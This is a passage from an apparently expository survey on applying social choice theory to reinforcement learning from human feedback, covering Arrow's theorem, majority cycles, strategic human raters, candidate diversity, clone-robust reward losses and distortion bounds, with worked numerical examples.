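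They also warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that direct public input cannot work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist William Riker drew a similar conclusion about democracy in 1982. Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgments and accepted that a good rule might sometimes break one.

Conitzer and colleagues treat the theorem as a guide to choosing a rule. In their summary of the decades of research that followed it, a rule for combining rankings has to relax independence if it is to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes. Many rules relax independence, and social choice theorists have compared them in detail, so a developer can ask which failures of independence would do the most damage. Conitzer and colleagues point to near-duplicate answers, which are common among a chatbot's candidates and which the Borda rule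 handles badly.

Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of his fairness conditions for every possible set of rankings. He did not show how often real raters produce a set that makes a rule fail. An and Du argue more generally that worst-case analysis can rule out methods that would do well on realistic data, and that its guarantees can fail when the population changes or people start to act strategically.

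### Other ways out, and what they cost

Relaxing independence is the way out that standard training already takes. There are others.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. A developer who disagrees can ask raters to score answers out of ten, then rank the answers by average score. The order of any two answers then depends only on their own scores, everyone's scores count, and a cycle is impossible. But the developer has to assume that a seven from one rater means the same as a seven from another.

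Numerical ratings do not help unless the raters' scales are comparable. Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, proves a version of Arrow's theorem for algorithms that learn from three or more sources of data, which may be individual people. Muandet requires that shifting or rescaling any one source's numbers leave the result unchanged, which is appropriate if the scales are not comparable. The only algorithms that also meet Muandet's forms of unanimity and independence learn from one source and ignore the rest.

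Another way out is to give up unrestricted domain. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majorities do not cycle if the alternatives lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked. The main example fits this description with S in the middle, because nobody ranks S last. Majorities there put P above S and S above Q. In the cycle, each answer comes last for about a third of the raters, so whichever answer goes in the middle, some raters rank it last. Morreau, in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same observation about Condorcet's original case. Developers cannot choose what raters care about, so they cannot count on preferences being single-peaked. A dislike of evasive answers, on top of views about the policy, was enough to produce the cycle.

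A language model can also vary its answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating probability distributions over answers as the alternatives, because any single answer to a controversial question leaves out something relevant. In the cycle, a model could give each answer about a third of the time, and the rule called maximal lotteries produces a similar mix. But two people who ask the same question may then get opposite answers, and neither can tell from one conversation that the model also gives the other answer.

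Finally, a rule can return several answers at once. Some voting rules select a small group of winners, and Conitzer and colleagues imagine a chatbot that presents them as a list of typical answers. They also note that a theorem like Arrow's covers rules that return a set of acceptable alternatives, so returning a set doesn't automatically avoid the impossibility. In the cycle, the obvious set contains all three answers, which doesn't help the developer choose among them. Someone still has to decide which answer the reply puts first and how much space each one gets.

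### How common cycles are

How much these results matter in practice depends partly on how often majority preferences form cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, ties aside, a reward model can side with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no cycle.

This test is less strict than the Bradley-Terry formula because only the order of the scores has to be right. The main example passes because any scores that rank P above S above Q agree with all three majorities. Standard training still puts S first, so a reward model that agrees with every majority can exist without standard training producing it.

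Any cycle among many answers contains a cycle of three, so it is enough to check triples. Liu and colleagues simulated random ways of dividing raters among the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. With more answers, cycles become almost certain. For n answers, the probability of at least one cycle is no lower than

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

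The proof assumes at least three raters, each of whom independently draws a strict ranking of all n answers. In one version, every ranking is equally likely. The other version uses the Luce model, in which each answer has a weight and a rater fills in the ranking from the top, choosing each next answer from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

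Neither version describes raters who belong to camps. In the Luce model, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. All raters share one set of underlying scores, and their judgments differ only by chance. Cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample. If the list of answers is fixed and their weights differ, adding raters brings the majorities into line with the weights, and the cycles disappear. The result applies when a few people judge many answers, which is fairly common in RLHF, but it is not evidence that disagreement about values produces cycles.

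A cycle may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers, in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them by a few points. A model that gave the fourth answer would please a majority in every comparison. But under the same assumptions, such winners become rare as the number of answers, n, grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance that one exists falls in proportion to 1/√n with three raters, and nearly in proportion to 1/n with a large panel.

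Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by the political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, which is enough to show that cycles occur among real people. The study long predates chatbots, though, and provides little evidence of how often cycles occur among raters of model answers.

### What a more detailed reward model exposes

Preferences can be inconsistent without a majority cycle, and Dong and colleagues use a measure that detects this. If a share p of raters prefers one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a score gap of log(p/(1 − p)) between them. The implied gaps around a loop of three answers should add up to zero, because the loop ends at the answer where it began. In the main example, the gaps from P to S to Q and back to P add up to 0.41 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 2.20. In the 35–33–32 example, which has a majority cycle, they add up to 2.08. The main example is therefore slightly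 more inconsistent by this measure.

The idea helps to make precise how Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error. They measure that error as excess loss, the training loss above the lowest level that anyone could reach by knowing the raters' shares exactly. For answers y and z:

excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(z)))

Here p is the share of raters who prefer y to z, and p̃ is the average of that share over pairs that the reward model cannot distinguish. The term σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the share that the fitted scores predict. The first average in the formula is the loss from merged answers, and the second is the loss from conflicting comparisons.

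Their example has three answers with two yes-or-no features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of raters prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. A reward model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third answers the same score, so it predicts an even split between them, although two thirds of raters prefer the third. A model that uses both features can give all three answers different scores, but no scores can reproduce these preferences, because the implied gaps around the loop add up to 3 · log 2, about 2.08, and the gaps between real scores must add up to zero.

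The extra feature does not reduce the loss here. Both models do best by predicting an even split on every pair, which leaves each with an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison. This loss comes entirely from lost information in the coarse model and entirely from the cycle in the detailed one.

Dong and colleagues tested the theory on real preferences from three datasets: joke ratings (Jester) and sushi rankings (Sushi), both converted into pairwise comparisons, and people's choices between chatbot replies (MT-Bench). They used existing language encoders to represent the items in more or less detail. On all three datasets, the two parts of the loss moved in opposite directions as the detail increased, which matches the theory's prediction.

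The finding that the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail should be treated with more caution. If a detailed representation keeps every distinction a coarser one makes, a reward model does not have to use the extra detail and can do just as well on the same comparisons. Adding detail therefore cannot raise the lowest achievable total, and any rise in the measured total probably comes from how the scores were fitted. A growing conflict term also does not show that majorities cycle, because the main example has a large conflict term and no cycle. When each pair has few judgments, chance alone will also make some triples inconsistent.

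Dong and colleagues tested whether repeated training would reach the right level of detail by itself. In each round, they refitted the reward model and then shifted the pool of answers towards high-scoring ones. They prove that this procedure need not reduce either kind of loss. The total loss rose over ten rounds on synthetic data.

### Raters who misreport

All of this assumes that raters answer honestly, which voting rules cannot in general guarantee. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can ever get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a strategyproof rule picks one winner from people's rankings, allows every ranking, and lets at least three different answers win, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one person's ranking always decides the winner.

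Under the Borda rule, 11 of P's supporters can make P win by falsely ranking Q above S. The ten raters who honestly put Q first prefer S to P, and they can respond by falsely ranking S first. This raises S's total from 1.19 to 1.29, above P's 1.20. S then wins again, so the winner depends on which group is better organised.

Conitzer and colleagues describe how a rater might gain by lying when answers are scored out of ten. One rater thinks an answer deserves 3 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest 3 produces an average of 5, but a false 0 lowers the average to 4, closer to what this rater wants. If the developer takes the median instead, the result is 6 either way, so the rater gains nothing by lying. This holds for raters who only want the final score to be close to their honest one. A rater who cares which answer scores highest may still have a reason to lie.

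Dai and Fleisig consider lying about preferences a less pressing problem in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible answers and the outcome is a scoring function. Their argument is less reassuring when organised users can coordinate their feedback on a well-known political question. Conitzer and colleagues note that raters have less to gain from lying when they know little about how others vote, but they compare relying on that ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security.

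Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider raters who want to influence the finished model. Each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its known features, using their own weights, and the developer wants the highest average value across raters. In one example, the first rater cares only about feature one and the second only about feature two. Answer a has half a unit of each feature, and answer b has three quarters of a unit of feature one and none of feature two.

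If both raters are honest, the developer chooses a, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. If the first rater pretends to dislike feature two as strongly as they like feature one, the average value appears to be 0.25 for a and 0.375 for b, so the developer switches to b. The first rater's value rises to 0.75, the second rater's falls to zero, and the true average drops from 0.5 to 0.375. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that for one existing method, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case destroy almost all the achievable value by exaggerating a preference about a feature that no rater really cares about.

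Full protection against strategic rating loses even more value in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k raters, a strategyproof method cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average value. Such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose only between two fixed answers. Suppose each of a hundred raters has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to that rater and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. Following one rater yields an average of 0.01. Choosing between two fixed answers can be even worse, because both may be worthless to everyone.

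Their proposed remedy limits what a rater can gain by lying but does not eliminate it. It estimates each rater's feature weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable weights within the margins. With d features and n comparisons from each rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), provided the rater's comparisons cover the full range of things the model might do.

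The average value that the method gives up is roughly √(d/k) + k · √(d/n), multiplied by constants that depend on the data. The second term grows with the number of raters, k. Keeping that term constant while going from ten raters to a hundred would take a hundred times as many comparisons from each rater, n, which is far more than developers usually collect.

The guarantees also require that the model can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others, which is doubtful for text because more thorough answers are usually longer. The first term shrinks with more raters only if the median weight settles close to the average weight. When 60% of raters weigh a feature one way and 40% the opposite way, the median stays with the larger group however many raters the developer adds. On such a question, the method reduces what raters gain by lying by making the result largely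 insensitive to how strongly the smaller group feels.

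## How the answers shown to raters limit the result

Raters can only choose among the answers they see, whether or not they report their preferences honestly. Suppose the starting model in the main example never produces P. Raters then compare only S and Q, and S wins 90–10. A developer might conclude that the raters nearly all favor S, although 60 of the 100 would have preferred P to both S and Q.

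Candidate answers usually come from the model in training or from similar models. If a view rarely appears in those answers, raters rarely have the chance to vote for it, and reinforcement learning can rarely reward it, because only answers that the model produces can earn a reward. A view that never appears cannot enter the permitted range, however many people hold it.

### What people chose and what models wrote

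Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined the size of this gap in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and picked the best of four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3, an open model made by Meta. The researchers chose the other three from answers Llama wrote when asked to express different values. Two represented opposite ends of a value scale, and the third was balanced.

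Most prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other goes from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. The countries differed little. In each one, the averages centred on "balanced", but many people leaned clearly towards one end or the other.

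Then 21 language models answered the same prompts in their own words, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of the human scores were at or above the lowest model scores on both scales. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

These figures probably overstate the real gap. The main results leave out every case in which a participant picked Llama's default answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and between 35% and 53% of the time elsewhere. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually duplicated one end of the scale. With those choices included, people's preferences shift towards self-expression, though a substantial share in every country still leans towards survival values.

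Some of the spread among people is also due to chance. Of the 20 prompts each person saw, about seven used each of these two scales. Without the default choices, a typical American's score on one scale averages only about three choices, so even people who chose at random would have spread out around the middle. A model's score varies much less by chance because it averages all the prompts. The survey is therefore better evidence that the models lean in one direction than that people vary as widely as their scores do.

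### Why more samples of the same kind do not help

Developers usually produce candidates by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in how it picks each word. If the model gives a traditional answer to a prompt 4% of the time, four independent samples will include at least one such answer only 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). Across the models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested, an average of 15% of four-answer sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained an answer expressing survival values. More randomness did not reliably help, since two answers can use different words to express the same values.

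The researchers instead asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

They then tested whether a model could learn a preference from such candidates. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and paired them with three collections of candidate answers. GPT-4o played a rater with one fixed preference, for example always picking the most traditional answer. After Llama was trained on these choices, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect. The table gives the win rates,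 in percent, for the larger of two Llama models after direct preference optimisation.

| Preference to be learned | Ordinary samples, one model | Ordinary samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| Secular-rational | 51 | 52 | 64 |
| Survival | 58 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-expression | 59 | 62 | 87 |

Sampling answers from 21 models barely helped, because the answers mostly reflect similar values. Even the preference for secular-rational values, which the models' answers already tend to express, was hard to learn from ordinary samples. When four answers express much the same values, a rater's choice among them reveals little about what that rater values.

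Negatively correlated samples also did best with the other methods that retrained the model. The gains were smaller when the researchers only added examples of past choices to the prompt. In one of these prompting tests, which aimed to teach the smaller model survival values, the original PRISM answers did better, at 49% against 43%.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result is stronger than their positive one. If a perfectly consistent artificial rater cannot convey a broad preference through ordinary samples, real raters are unlikely to do so. For the positive result, the researchers asked for answers with diverse values and then tested two scales of values, so it does not establish that the method would reveal other kinds of preference.

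### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. In each comparison, a rater picked one answer out of four. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the rater's written explanation of the choice. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can estimate how opinion divides on a single prompt, which they couldn't do with only one rater per prompt.

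However, the dataset has gaps on contested questions. The researchers generated the shared prompts with an instruction that ruled out politics, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Raters could bring up politics in their own prompts, but those lack the overlap between raters that makes the shared prompts useful. Llama also wrote all the candidate answers, so any view it leaves out when prompted for variety is still missing. Only a preliminary study, with about 200 people per country, let participants write the answer they wanted.

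Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a varied set of answers can omit positions that people hold and include positions that hardly anyone holds. To find out whether a set covers the views in a population, a developer has to ask that population.

### How the mix of candidates changes the winner

More varied candidates can also change which answer wins. The Borda rule averages an answer's results against its rivals, so the outcome of standard training depends on how often each rival appears. P does 10 points better than S against any version of P or S, but 30 points worse against any version of Q, because 90 raters prefer S to Q and only 60 prefer P to Q. S therefore comes first only if versions of Q make up more than a quarter of the candidates.

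When each answer has one version, Q makes up a third, and S wins. In a second case, two paraphrases of S are added, and raters split evenly between the three versions.

| Answer | Borda score with three candidates | Borda score after adding two paraphrases of S |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| S | 0.650 | 0.575 |
| Q | 0.250 | 0.175 |

P now ranks first instead of S, although no rater's preferences have changed. Half of S's comparisons are now with its own paraphrases and can only end in ties, so its large win over Q counts for less.

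A starting model that seldom argues against the policy will produce few versions of Q, which favours P. If the model is told to write diverse answers, it may produce Q as often as the others, which favours S.

Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates arise because a model tends to give mostly a few kinds of answer to a prompt, each in many versions that differ in length, order or phrasing. How many versions reach the raters depends largely on sampling and filtering. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) warn in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that people can also add near-duplicates deliberately. In the example, supporters of P who could add candidates would help P by adding paraphrases of S, the answer they want to defeat.

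### A loss that discounts near-duplicates

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition called independence of clones: adding copies of a candidate should not change who wins an election. Procaccia and colleagues adapt this condition to reward models. They treat each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together. In practice the coordinates come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text.

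A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of candidates and any tolerance δ above zero, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one has only small effects:

- The new answer and its neighbour receive rewards within δ of each other.
- No existing candidate's reward changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the developer knows the true share of raters who prefer each answer to each other answer.

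Standard training fails this test. In the proof, three answers have Borda totals of 1.59, 1.50 and 1.41, and adding an exact copy of the lowest-ranked answer moves the second-ranked answer above the first. A developer could merge exact copies before training. Paraphrases are harder to handle because similarity is a matter of degree, so any cut-off will separate some pairs that are almost as similar as the pairs it merges.

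Procaccia and colleagues instead give each answer a weight according to how much of the space it represents. The developer first chooses a space of possible answers. The weight w(y) of candidate y is the fraction of that space that lies closer to y than to any other candidate, with ties divided equally. All the weights together add up to 1. The developer then multiplies the loss from each comparison by the weights of both answers:

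L_w(r) = − sum over y and z of { w(y) · w(z) · Pr(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) } + (λ/2) · sum over y of { w(y) · r(y)² }

Apart from the weights, the first sum is the standard loss. The last term is a penalty on large rewards, and λ sets its strength. If all the weights are equal, minimising this loss gives the same rewards as the standard method with that penalty. Otherwise the fitted rewards rank answers by a weighted Borda score:

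weighted Borda(y) = sum over z of { w(z) · Pr(y over z) }

Here an answer's comparison with itself counts as an even split.

For example, if P, S and Q are at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a line from 0 to 1, the points closest to P run from 0 to 0.3, so P has a weight of 0.3. S has a weight of 0.4 and Q has 0.3. The weighted scores are 0.57 for P and 0.59 for S, so S wins. Adding paraphrases of S at 0.49 and 0.51 gives the three versions of S a combined weight of 0.41 and leaves P and Q with 0.295 each. The scores still round to 0.57 and 0.59, and S stays ahead.

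Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones if each rater's opinion of an answer changes only gradually with the answer's position. Adding a near-copy of an answer hardly changes the total loss, because the copy takes most of its weight from the original and raters judge the two almost alike. The weighted loss also approximates the standard loss over every possible answer, using the nearest candidate in place of each missing one.

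The theorem does not specify how close a copy has to be in practice. In one illustration, three answers are at corners of a square, and one has a weight of 37.5%. Adding a copy of that answer a tenth of a side away gives the pair a combined weight of 42%. The method also cannot compensate for a missing view or remove the starting model's tendencies, which still affect how often the trained model gives each answer.

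Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance scored highest on the original data, but those about art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the average scores for the three topics barely changed. Each answer appeared in only one comparison, so the method worked with far less data per answer than the theorem assumes. But the test used only one prompt and simulated raters, and Procaccia and colleagues caution that it does not show how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice.

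### Who decides when two answers count as the same

The weights depend on the answers' positions, which come from an embedding the developer chooses. Suppose another embedding places S at 0.7, nearer to Q, because a survey of both sides repeats many of the objections to the policy. Q's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and P now wins by 0.56 to 0.54, although the raters and the candidates haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues write that the method replaces finding duplicates with "specifying when responses count as close".

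Answers with similar wording can express very different opinions. "The policy is just" and "the policy is unjust" are almost the same text. The two dates for Malaysia's independence, 1957 and 1963, differ by two digits but reflect different histories. If an embedding places such answers close together, raters' opinions change sharply over a short distance, which undermines the assumption behind the theorem. The weighted loss would then treat opposing answers as near-copies and make them share one region's weight.

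Even a careful human reader could not always decide whether two answers are different. One answer might defend legal abortion by arguing that women have a right to control their bodies, and another by arguing that bans make abortion more dangerous. Supporters of legal abortion may care a great deal which argument a chatbot gives, while opponents may see the two answers as the same.

A developer could let the raters' rankings decide which answers count as the same. By Tideman's definition, candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. S and Q are clones in the main example, even though they say different things, because 60 raters rank P above both and the other 40 rank P below both. Under Tideman's condition, removing Q should therefore not affect whether P wins. Without Q, P beats S 60–40, so a rule that satisfies the condition and follows the majority between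 two candidates must choose P. Procaccia and colleagues require clones to be close in space and raters to value them almost equally. S and Q fail that test, since 90 of the 100 raters prefer S to Q, and the weighted loss can keep S in first place. The choice between two reasonable definitions of "the same answer" can therefore decide the winner even when no answer is a paraphrase of another.

Other ways of handling duplicates involve the same choice. Procaccia and colleagues mention a different weighting scheme by Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) and suggest grouping similar answers before training so that each group has more comparisons. Grouping also helps on contested questions because a developer can publish the groups. People could then object that the developer had merged two distinct positions or split one in two. Such objections are much harder to make about an embedding.

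Developers who prefer weights can test how much their choices affect the result. Procaccia and colleagues repeated the Paris experiment with other definitions of the space of possible answers and found similar results. On a contested question, a developer could also retrain with a second embedding. If a different answer then comes first, the raters' judgments alone did not determine the winner.

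## What comparisons leave out: how much people care

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. Suppose 51 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B by 0.1, on a scale from 0 (worthless to that rater) to 1 (ideal), and the other 49 prefer B by 0.9. If everyone chooses their preferred answer, A wins 51–49. Yet average satisfaction is 0.39 lower with A than with B (0.49 × 0.9 − 0.51 × 0.1). The developer sees a near tie and cannot tell that the raters who chose A barely care.

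The same problem affects the main example. An answer's utility to a rater is the value that the rater places on it. The two sets of utilities below produce the same rankings of P, S and Q.

| Raters | First version: P, S, Q | Second version: P, S, Q |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.1, 0 |
| 30 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 |
| 10 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 1 |
| Average | 0.60, 0.93, 0.25 | 0.92, 0.45, 0.37 |

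In the first version, P's supporters like S almost as much and everyone else finds P worthless, so S is the best answer on average, and the Borda rule picks it. In the second, P's supporters care a great deal and the other 40 hardly mind, so Copeland's rule does better by picking P. If raters always click the answer they prefer, both versions produce the same clicks, and no rule based on those clicks can pick the best answer in both.

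### Why pooled results do not give the average

Real raters are not perfectly consistent, and their inconsistency carries some information about strength. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes click on B, while someone who strongly prefers B rarely slips. A common way to model this is to apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each rater separately:

Pr(a rater picks A over B) = σ(η · [u(A) − u(B)])

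Here u(A) and u(B) are the rater's utilities, and η is how closely the rater's choices follow them. At η = 4.6, a rater picks an ideal answer over a worthless one 99% of the time. In the first example, A's 51 mild supporters then pick A only 61% of the time, while B's 49 supporters pick B 98% of the time, so B wins 68% to 32%. A wins only if η is above about 39, when even raters with mild preferences almost always pick the answer they prefer.

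Noise gives the better result here, but it does not solve the problem in general. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled results would reveal the average difference in utility only if the probability of a choice rose linearly with that difference. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens out, so a rater who already picks B 99% of the time can hardly pick it more often, however much more they like it.

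With η still at 4.6, suppose 20 raters value answer B at 1 and answer A at 0, while another 80 value A at 0.109 and B at 0. The 20 almost always pick B and the 80 pick A 62% of the time, so the pooled result is 50–50, even though B's average utility is 0.20 and A's is 0.087. If every rater's values for A and B were swapped, the result would still be 50–50, but A's average would be more than twice B's. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that anonymous comparisons cannot reliably reveal even which answer has the higher average utility.

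They also give an example about summary length. A third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the last third value medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries average 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but medium wins each comparison by about 50.3 to 49.7, so standard training ranks it first. How much such a small lead matters in practice depends on the rest of the training. With β at 10, a model that started by giving all three equally often would give the medium summary only 36% of the time. If the developer first reduced the data to majority labels, medium would win every comparison 100 to 0.

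Shirali and colleagues looked for the effect in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. The Borda rule ranked the third of the four options highest, but the fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. But the survey did not measure strength of preference, so the researchers inferred it from how many Republicans, Democrats and others chose each option. This assumes that everyone in a group shares the same utilities.

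### How far a rule can fall short

Developers who cannot identify the best answer may still want to know how much they could lose by choosing another. Social choice theorists measure this loss with distortion. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the measure to model training, assuming that each rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1.

distortion of a rule = the largest value, over all possible populations, of { best achievable average utility ÷ average utility of what the rule chooses }

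A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case the rule achieves half of what was possible. If raters never make mistakes, the distortion of majority voting has no upper limit. In the 51–49 case, if each rater's less preferred answer is worth nothing to them, the best possible result is 0.441 and majority voting achieves 0.051, a ratio of about 8.6. This ratio grows without limit as the majority's preference gets weaker.

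Limits are possible because raters' choices are noisy. The table gives Gölz and colleagues' results for unlimited comparisons and no drift penalty. Nash learning trains a model towards a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average.

| Method | Distortion | At η = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least about η when η is large, and at most of order η² | more than 2.34, at most 5.50 |
| Nash learning | about η/2 | 2.34 |
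| Best possible rule with one comparison per rater | about η/2 | 2.34 |

The exact expression behind "about η/2" is (η/2) · (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)), which measures how much the choice curve bends. At η = 4.6, a tiny difference in utility changes a rater's choice probability at a rate of 1.15 per unit, but a full difference of 1 changes it by only 0.49. Weak preferences can therefore count up to about 2.3 times as much per unit of utility as strong ones.

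Nash learning's mix of answers at least ties with the best answer, so the best answer can be at most 2.34 times as good. The Borda rule compares its winner and the best answer with the other candidates, not directly with each other. The proof therefore has to allow for the error twice, which squares the ratio to about 5.50.

Gölz and colleagues show that no rule can do better by using a population like the one with 20 and 80 raters, but with many answers. A small minority loves one answer, everyone else mildly likes all the others, and every comparison comes out 50–50. The developer can only guess which answer the minority loves, and with hundreds of answers the guess will almost certainly be wrong. If each rater makes several comparisons, a more elaborate rule might identify that answer from patterns in individual raters' choices. In that case, the bound covers only rules that give little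 probability to an answer that loses to every other answer by a majority. The Borda rule and Nash learning are both such rules.

### When the model must stay close to its starting point

The results for RLHF get much worse when training limits how far the model may drift. Gölz and colleagues study a fixed limit on the KL divergence and show that it is equivalent to the usual penalty. Under this limit, Nash learning keeps its guarantee of about η/2, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. The same is true of direct preference optimisation, which is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis.

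In a numerical example of their construction, there are three answers, X, Y and Z, and η is 4.6. Of 100 raters, 96 value Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 4 value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Z appears among the candidates 150 times as often as X or Y, so nearly all the evidence about X and Y comes from comparisons with Z. X wins 4.6% of these and Y wins 4.9%, because four raters strongly prefer Y. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, although X wins 70% of direct comparisons between the two.

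This would do no harm if the model could give Z, which has the highest score. But suppose the starting model almost never gives Z, and the drift limit keeps it rare. That leaves mainly X and Y, and training moves the model towards Y, which has an average utility of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for X. The ratio is about 5 here, and about 600 in a similar construction with η at 10.

If the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can have no limit, whatever the value of η. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between pairs of chatbots. Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, so the two chatbots in each pair are not drawn independently.

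In the construction above, raters mostly judge an answer that the model hardly ever gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* attributes the exponential loss to this mismatch. It analyses a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme rewards, and finds that in a representative case distortion grows roughly in proportion to η · B. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency in the comparison data to its frequency in the starting model's output. With no mismatch, distortion is of order η, which no rule can improve on by more than a constant factor.

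This is reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers. Those who reuse a public dataset of other models' answers have less protection, though a moderate mismatch does only moderate damage because of the logarithm.

These figures describe worst cases, not an actual chatbot. A distortion of 2.34 means that users would get 43% of the satisfaction they could have had in the least favourable population that the assumptions allow, and they could get more in others. In the first version of the main example, the Borda rule picks the best answer despite its weaker guarantee. The 99% consistency behind η = 4.6 is only an illustration. If raters chose a worthless answer over an ideal one only once in a thousand times, the best possible guarantee would weaken to 3.46.

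The bounds also apply to each prompt separately and assume unlimited comparisons. They are most useful for testing claims about what a method guarantees. For example, if a company has only one anonymous click from each person but says its training maximises average user satisfaction, it must be relying on further assumptions about those people.

### Asking each rater for more

A developer might also care how satisfaction is spread. Two answers can have the same average satisfaction when one suits everybody moderately and the other delights half the users and appals the rest. One comparison per rater can't reveal this difference. The result is 50–50 whether all the raters are indifferent between P and Q and click at random, or half strongly prefer P and half strongly prefer Q. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*,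 prove that more raters would not help, because two groups with exactly opposite preferences cancel out on every pair of answers.

A second comparison from each rater can distinguish the two populations. Suppose each rater sees two different pairs, each with one answer for the policy and one against it. About half of the indifferent raters will pick the same side both times, and nearly all of the devoted raters will. The pooled result for each pair is still 50–50 in both populations, so the developer has to record which choices came from the same rater.

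Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences, under three main conditions:

- Each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its known features.
- The developer can produce a pair of answers that differ in any chosen direction, meaning any combination of features.
- Every rater's list of weights has the same overall length, so raters differ in what they care about but not in how much they care overall.

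Under the same conditions, and if raters always pick the answer they prefer, one comparison per rater reveals the average after all:

average weights = (1/c) · average over directions q of { share of raters who prefer the answer further along q · q }

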